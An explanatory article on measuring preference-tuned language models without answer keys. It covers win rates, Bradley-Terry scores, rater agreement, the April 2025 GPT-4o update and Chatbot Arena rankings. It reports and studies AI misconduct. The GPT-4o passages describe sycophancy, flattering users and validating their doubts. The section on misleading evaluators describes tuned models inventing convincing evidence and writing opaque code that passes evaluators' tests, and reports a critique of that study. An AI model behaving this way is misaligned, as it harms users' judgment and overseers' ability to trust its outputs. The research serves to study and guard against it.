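# Measuring improvement from preference tuning when no ground truth exists

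## How answers are compared when there is no answer key

Preference tuning trains a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, on judgments of which of two answers is better. Before this stage, the model has already learned grammar, facts and much else from a very large body of writing. Developers then use the comparisons to change how closely it follows instructions, how much it says, what tone it takes and when it declines to answer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call learning from human preferences the de facto method for this stage of training.

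Much of what preference tuning changes, unlike arithmetic, has no answer key. For example, there is no single correct birthday poem, and no correct answer to whether a reply was too long. Developers who want to know whether the tuning worked therefore usually collect more judgments. In a side-by-side comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same prompt, ideally without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model standing in for a person. Either way, the result is an average of opinions, and it is hard to know how much to trust that average.

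### From comparisons to a tuned model

The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made out of its earlier model GPT-3. It is history by now. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described their judges, instructions and disagreements in a detail that has since become rare. (Xu and colleagues cite an analysis according to which the major developers virtually stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.)

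OpenAI's procedure had three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine to a prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts. From these pairs the team fitted a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. Each pair adds a penalty during the fitting:

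penalty = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two answers get equal rewards, the penalty is 0.69. It shrinks towards zero as the preferred answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's, and grows without limit as it falls below. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A further penalty for straying too far from the model from step one limited how much the training could exploit quirks of the reward model.

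*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that avoiding the reward model is useful because a reliable one is hard to train, and a poor one can badly affect every later step. Both this method and training with a reward model still depend on somebody comparing two answers and choosing the one they prefer.

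OpenAI's customers mostly asked for things that have no answer key. Labellers classified about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. The team also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections made up largely of tasks that automatic metrics can score. On the customers' prompts, the resulting models won 30% and 27% of comparisons against a common baseline (GPT-3 after step one only), while InstructGPT won 73%. The first version of preference tuning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks with answer keys, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, even though the labellers preferred its answers. The team later recovered most of that loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

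### The InstructGPT evaluation

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and they both supplied the training comparisons and judged the finished model. OpenAI screened candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and on how well they could write a careful reply to a delicate prompt. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

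For the main evaluation, labellers read answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, marked faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the answers. They were encouraged to declare a tie when two answers seemed about equally good. For most tasks, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas the instructions for collecting training data had put helpfulness first. The labellers therefore graded the model by a somewhat different standard from the one used to train it. OpenAI did this on purpose because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it cared about in the end.

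The labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

Two labellers gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. If 84% of labellers favoured the same answer on every pair, two labellers picked at random would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). That would be a clear majority with a sizeable minority against it. Real pairs vary, and labellers will have been nearly unanimous on some and closely divided on others.

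InstructGPT might merely have learned the tastes of the labellers who were now judging it, so the team hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group, and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. This makes that explanation somewhat less likely, but the second group came from the same two suppliers as the first and probably resembled it.

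### Win rates and their margins

The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins against an opponent, usually with a tie counted as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose judges compare a tuned model's answers with its predecessor's 200 times and record 110 wins, 30 ties and 60 losses for the tuned model. The win rate is (110 + 15) / 200, or 62.5%, with each tie counted as half a win. Leaving out the ties would give 64.7%, and counting only outright wins would give 55%, so a published win rate is hard to interpret without the rule for ties.

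Another 200 comparisons would have come out a little differently. Scoring each comparison as 1, ½ or 0 for a win, tie or loss by the new model gives a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.444. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, on either side of the mean, from roughly 56% to 69%. The interval excludes 50%, which is decent evidence that judges like these prefer the new model on prompts like these. Halving the margin would take four times as many comparisons.

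Margins of this size are common in the field. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 points, which gives a margin of nearly 8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question rather than comparing their averages, because the difficulty of each question then largely cancels out. Side-by-side comparisons already have this advantage, since both models answer the same prompt.

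The simple interval assumes that the 200 verdicts are independent, but often they aren't. Judging 40 prompts five times each gives less information than judging 200 prompts once. OpenAI's team had a version of this problem in training. When it shuffled all the pairs from its rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated. Evaluators usually correct for this by treating all the verdicts on one prompt as a block when computing the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The figure is second-hand and concerns evaluations in general. If it held for the example, the true margin would be between 10 and 15 points, and at the upper end the interval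 would include 50%.

Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If all the judges favor long answers, or tend to pick whichever answer comes first, the estimate is biased but the margin of error is still 6 points.

### Putting models on one scale

A win rate also depends on the opponent. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt carefully written to help it follow instructions. Ranking models by their average win rate would therefore favor those with weak opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

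The standard solution is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Every competitor gets a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 5 and 3, A wins 5/8 of the time, which is the 62.5% of the example. Statisticians usually work with the logarithms of the strengths. Writing u for the logarithm of a and v for the logarithm of b, the same formula becomes

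P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. A computer finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. This works even if some models were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. If judges can declare ties, each tie is again usually counted as half a win for each model.

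The second formula is also the σ in the reward model's penalty. Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to individual answers when training a reward model and to whole models when ranking chatbots. A developer may therefore train and grade a model with the same mathematics, which assumes that a single number per answer or per model is enough to describe what people prefer.

Leaderboards often print the scores on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion from a win rate P is

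gap = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A win rate of 62.5% means odds of 5 to 3, or a gap of about 89 Elo points. The ends of its interval convert to gaps of about 44 and 136 points, so the true lead could be small or rather large. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to about 300 points.

The InstructGPT results allow a rough test of the Bradley-Terry formula. Against the common baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons and the FLAN-tuned model won 29.8%. Dividing InstructGPT's odds by the FLAN model's gives odds of 6.5 to 1, so InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time. When the labellers compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78%, plus or minus 4 points. The formula predicted the right winner but overestimated its lead. Bradley-Terry scores are a convenient summary, but their predictions for pairs that nobody has compared deserve some caution, especially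 when the sampling of comparisons is skewed, as on some public leaderboards.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. The 72.6% above is a raw agreement. Its weakness is that raters will sometimes agree by luck: two people who toss fair coins instead of reading the answers agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general form:

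kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each verdict. The table shows two pairs of raters, each pair judging 100 comparisons without ties.

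| | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater picks A 50 times | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Each rater picks A 90 times | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |

Raw agreement is 84% in both rows. In the second row, both raters pick A 90% of the time, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items even if each chose at random at that rate. Their actual agreement is only two percentage points higher.

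Kappa therefore depends on how the verdicts are coded. If A stands for the answer on the left, and the order is random, careful raters choose A about half the time and chance agreement is near 50%. If A instead stands for a particular model that is much better than the other, the same verdicts give higher chance agreement and a lower kappa. If the InstructGPT labellers had chosen left and right equally often and never declared a tie, their 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.45.

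Other preference data look worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, where four annotators compared the answers directly, kappa was 0.27. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each answer separately, it was 0.39. (Both are weighted kappas, which count a strong disagreement more heavily than a slight one.)

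### Consistent judges can still be wrong

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues against treating low agreement between raters as a sign of bad data, or high agreement as a sign of good data. It uses a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity, which is whether the measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but it can't establish validity, because raters may misunderstand a concept in the same way or faithfully follow the same poor instructions.

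Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe an extreme case: a judge model that always picks the answer in the first position. If it is given the same pairs in the same order again, it will repeat every verdict. Its test-retest reliability (its agreement with itself over time) is therefore perfect, even though its verdicts don't depend on the content of the answers.

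Ouyang and colleagues report a subtler case from their own model, InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and went through the factors involved. The pumpkin would very probably be destroyed. The researchers suspected that their own instructions had caused the problem. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, so the labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. If so, adding more labellers under the same instructions would have made the measurement more reliable without correcting the fault.

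The labellers also had to guess from the text alone what the customers wanted, because they had not written the prompts and could not see where an answer would be used. The 85% is therefore a sound measure of which answers these contractors preferred under these instructions, but only an indirect measure of whether customers were better served. Even so, a margin that wide very likely had something to do with usefulness.

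Agreement remains the usual evidence of quality partly because it is easy to compute and needs no answer key. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Several acknowledged that high agreement did not imply correct labels, but felt they had to reach it for outsiders to accept the data. Researchers rarely ask the same rater to label an item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported test-retest reliability.

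### Why raters disagree

Two raters can disagree because one of them was tired or careless and misread the prompt, skimmed the longer answer or clicked the wrong button.

Annotators can also disagree because the question was ambiguous. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer was a short speech, in character, about being robust and scalable. The other displayed a command line and waited for input. An annotator who read the prompt as a request for role-play in prose could reasonably prefer the first, while one who wanted a simulated terminal would prefer the second.

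Raters can also understand a question in the same way but want different things from the answer. For example, MultiPref has two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Some people want the considerations laid out, and others want a quick reply.

Only a careless verdict is an error, because the rater would take it back after a proper second look and so it does not reflect the rater's own judgment. The two readers of the database prompt were judging different questions, and each gave a correct verdict. The two necklace buyers each reported their own preference accurately, and neither missed a fact about which length is better, because there is no such fact beyond their preferences.

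What a developer should do about disagreement depends on whether it comes from error or ambiguity. Harvey and colleagues, who list a few more causes, recommend retraining or filtering annotators when the cause is error and rewriting the instructions when it is ambiguity. They also describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the task more likely had no clear answer.

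Adding raters is the standard way to reduce noise, but it helps only with carelessness. If each of five raters independently gives the right verdict 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. It then makes sense to use the majority verdict as the gold label, the rating that everyone afterwards treats as correct. But suppose 60% of people want the short answer about necklaces and 40% want the long one. Asking a thousand raters instead of five gives a more precise estimate of the 60%, but a gold label of "short is better" is still wrong for the other 40%. A win rate also hides this kind of disagreement. A 50% win rate may mean that nobody cares which model they get, or that half the judges strongly prefer one and half the other.

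Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers in 14% and 24%. This last category covers mistakes that some annotators overlooked and others judged more or less severely, so it includes differences in judgment as well as carelessness. The sorting also required judgment, and when three of the researchers labelled the same examples, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Even so, carelessness could be the main cause only if the sorting were very inaccurate.

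The cause of a disagreement is much harder to establish for any single pair. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements as they read, partly to separate real differences of opinion from low confidence and poor work. A simpler check is to ask the same person again. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation, and repeating the question should help tell them apart, since a slip tends to disappear while a preference for short answers returns. Repetition may not reveal an ambiguous prompt, because the rater may interpret it the same way both times. A better test for ambiguity is to clarify the prompt and see whether the disagreement goes away. All of these checks require several judgments of the same pair. OpenAI had a single contractor label most of its comparisons to save money, so those labels can't show whether other people would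 have chosen the other answer.

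## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: users preferred a worse model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it, and probably did, but OpenAI mistakenly took this as proof that the model had improved.

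### What OpenAI changed and what it checked

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, all focused on personality and helpfulness. It trained each one much as it had trained InstructGPT, but with several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The relative weights of these signals shaped how the model behaved.

The April update added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It did not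 report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

Before launch, OpenAI put the model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Impressions of experienced staff who talked with the model | Some found it slightly off |
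| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. According to OpenAI, the uneasy testers did not explicitly flag it either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company weighed good numbers against the testers' vague discomfort and launched the update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog commentary on OpenAI's statement, considered this decision the biggest miss.

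The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later and more critical account in the New York Times, reported that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone found the April candidate too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but the candidate had won its A/B tests because users returned more often. If that is right, the testers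 had identified the problem quite precisely, and OpenAI's own description of their doubts was too mild. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

### How approval can rise while quality falls

A thumbs-up is easy to collect and usually goes with a good answer, but it is only a proxy for the quality the developer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start to optimise it.

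Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The model can point out the weakness or praise the plan. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the developer's primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the praise scores 0.4 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) If w is the weight on approval, the total is

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval

| Weight on approval | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for praise |
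|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Increasing the weight to 0.2 and then to 0.4 doesn't change which answer wins. At 0.6, praise wins, and training then pushes the model towards it. Approval rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while quality as measured by the primary signal halves. Several changes could therefore pass their separate tests and still cause harm when combined, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened.

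Optimising for approval can improve a model. Users dislike a model that ignores their questions, so fixing that fault raises both approval and quality. Optimising for approval starts to make the model worse when the easy faults are gone and agreeing with users becomes one of the easier ways left to please them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. The suspected cause is that people prefer answers that affirm their stance. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) suggests that if agreeable answers tend to get high ratings, the reward model could learn to treat agreement as a feature of a good answer, which training then reinforces. The paper also argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem.

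That last claim looks too strong. In Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, the researchers tested a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a bad kind of answer, such as one that confirms a user's distorted belief or takes over a personal decision. For each prompt they sampled up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and let the reward model choose the best. Choosing from more answers made the bad kind neither much more common nor much rarer. This reward model did not push towards pleasing the user at any cost, though it offered little protection either. (The model that classified the answers was noisy, so a small effect could have escaped notice.)

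### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the new or old version of a product and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. OpenAI's test was therefore a real experiment, and a better one than asking a few enthusiasts. However, it measured approval and use over a short period, averaged across participants.

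An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 10,000 people try a new version and it harms one in a thousand, or about ten of them. Even if all ten switch from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the approval rate drops by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice if everybody else is slightly happier. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the same rate, 500,000 of them would be harmed.

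Timing is another difficulty, because someone who gets praise for a business plan can press thumbs-up immediately but will find out only months later whether the plan was any good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a user whom ChatGPT's sycophancy had left "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

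Users give a harmful answer a low rating when they notice the harm, but some never notice it. Sharma and colleagues also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a model to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over a moral judgment or a personal decision. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret. The data are observational and don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer, so they don't prove that the distortion itself caused the approval.

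Another weakness of OpenAI's A/B test was that it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just used to train it. OpenAI had guarded against a similar problem with InstructGPT by bringing in labellers who had produced none of the training data. The participants in an A/B test may also be new, but this helps only if their tastes differ from those of the users whose ratings trained the model, and they won't differ in this respect if nearly everyone likes being agreed with.

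### Do tuned models make people worse judges?

A sycophantic model wins approval by telling people what they want to hear. Tuning might also teach a model to hide its mistakes, which would mislead even a rater who cares only about accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with answer keys so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. The models they tested, with about 7 billion parameters, are old and small by current standards.

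In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers tuned the reading model with two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because they had seen that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

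They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They approved more of the answers after tuning, although the answers were barely more correct.

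| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the reading model was tuned with the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance at judging its answers. The readers used the full three minutes with both the tuned and untuned models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's work, so the evaluators were not putting in less effort. The tuned reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The tuned programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests.

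These results need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The tuned model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not score its answers for correctness, so learning to sound right was almost the only way to increase its reward. In the programming task, training truncated roughly a third of the prompts.

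Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the reading task with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings.

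The original experiment's finding about human evaluators still stands. People with a few minutes to check answers approved many more of one model's errors than of another's. It is much less clear how often ordinary preference tuning produces a model whose errors are approved more often, and the figures above probably exaggerate it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products that optimised for user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from the judgements of hired annotators, whom a developer can train and give time to check answers.

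But hired annotators have blind spots too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers checked 300 examples per type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. A second group's ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Confident answers may sometimes be better, but a reward model fitted to ratings like these would learn to score confident answers higher even when they were no better.

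### How much do people like sycophancy?

Experiments in 2026 largely support OpenAI's A/B result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But the endorsement also worsened their judgment, leaving them about 25% surer they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

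The study had no neutral condition, so the participants may just have disliked being told off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of a model, unlabelled and in random order. All three had the same instructions about tone. Of the participants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

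In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations and rated them as more helpful than users of the neutral version did. But users of the sycophantic version also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though this measure was exploratory. An A/B test that collected only ratings of the conversations would have missed this difference and counted the sycophantic version as an improvement.

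People seem to like flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent OpenAI model, four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the model without special instructions. But the two versions told to be sycophantic were rated no higher than the ordinary model. Perhaps that model was already about as agreeable as people like.

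The kind of flattery also matters. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's trust in a chatbot rose modestly with its excitement and fell modestly with its obsequiousness. A team that averaged the two could conclude that sycophancy has almost no effect on trust.

### Testing for sycophancy before launch

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over personality and other behavioural problems, even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It would release some updates to volunteers first. OpenAI did not specify in its statement how much sycophancy would be too much.

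Researchers can test for sycophancy on tasks that have no answer key by changing something that should not affect the answer. In one test by Naveed and Fain, the model comments on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics twice, and in one case the user adds that they really like it. The remark doesn't change the quality of the work, so nobody needs to know how good the work is. In 94.7% of the cases where one set of comments was warmer, it was the set for the user who liked the work, even without any instruction to flatter. Another test presents a quarrel from each side in turn. In about a quarter of 1,591 quarrels, the ordinary model told both narrators that they were not in the wrong.

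They also used a test with an answer key, in which the model answers factual questions while a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer. The model ended with 59.6% correct by default and 81.9% when instructed to put accuracy first. Without the pressure, on a different set of questions, the two versions scored about the same, so the gap probably reflects how easily pressure changed their answers rather than a difference in factual knowledge. These results are from November 2026, and they show that a current model still yielded to pressure quite often a year and a half after the GPT-4o update.

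Tests like these measure only some aspects of quality. A model that gave every poem the same insulting comment would pass the first test perfectly. That test's result also depends on GPT-4o, the judge model that compares the comments.

### Which claims can user approval support?

Users' preferences are still evidence, and for some questions they are the best evidence available. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that users missed GPT-4o's friendly manner after GPT-5 appeared, and that OpenAI restored a warmer tone in October 2025. Those users knew what they found pleasant. Someone who asks for a lighter birthday poem or a shorter email can also judge well whether the answer is good enough.

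How much a user's rating shows depends on whether the user knows the relevant facts when giving it. Users know at once whether an answer was rude or dealt with what they had asked, but they often can't tell whether a medical claim is true, and they can't yet know whether advice about a marriage will turn out well. An A/B result like OpenAI's therefore supports the claim that users liked the new version more in its first days. It is weaker evidence that the version was more useful, and almost no evidence that it was more accurate or left people better off. OpenAI also had no answer key when it judged the April model worse. It concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations after two days of watching early use, internal signals and user feedback.

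Developers could also test what users are approving of. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked their accurate version because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed. An experiment could settle this by varying only the model's warmth and keeping its position fixed. Cheng and colleagues did something close to this in one of their studies with written scenarios. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how highly people rated the answers or how sure they were of being right, whereas endorsement raised both. If that holds more widely, a developer could give users the friendly tone they ask for without telling them that they are right.

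## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: ranking models by public votes

Chatbot Arena publicly collects votes similar to those OpenAI collected privately from its own users when it tested its April update. Anyone can type a prompt on the Arena website, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site then uses the votes to rank the models. Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. It is now called Arena, and was previously called LMArena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) thought that billions of dollars of investment depended on its scores by then.

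### How votes become scores

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site's code computed the scores. The code counted every win as two wins and every tie as one win and one loss, which gives a tie the usual weight of half a win. It then rescaled the scores and shifted them so that Mixtral 8x7B, an old model, had an arbitrary 1,114 points.

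The top models' scores are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 Elo points over 19 places, or about 3 points per place, so a ten-point error can easily move a model three places.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, sets out several assumptions that the scores depend on. One is that sampling is unbiased, meaning the votes behind a model's score are representative of how it performs. Arena can show some models more often than others without violating this assumption. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of all battles (Arena's word for side-by-side comparisons), while no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the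 best models more often to improve users' experience, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds that it reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased. Extra battles narrow a model's margin of error and give its developer more data, but they don't by themselves raise its score the way discarding its bad results does.

Another assumption is transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C by a margin that follows from the other two. This can fail when models are good at different things, and the failure distorts the ranking more when the mix of prompts changes. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, in which B beat D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. Most tasks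 suited B at first, and the mix then moved towards tasks that suited D. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and did not face D on the later tasks. The final ranking placed B and C too high and A and D too low.

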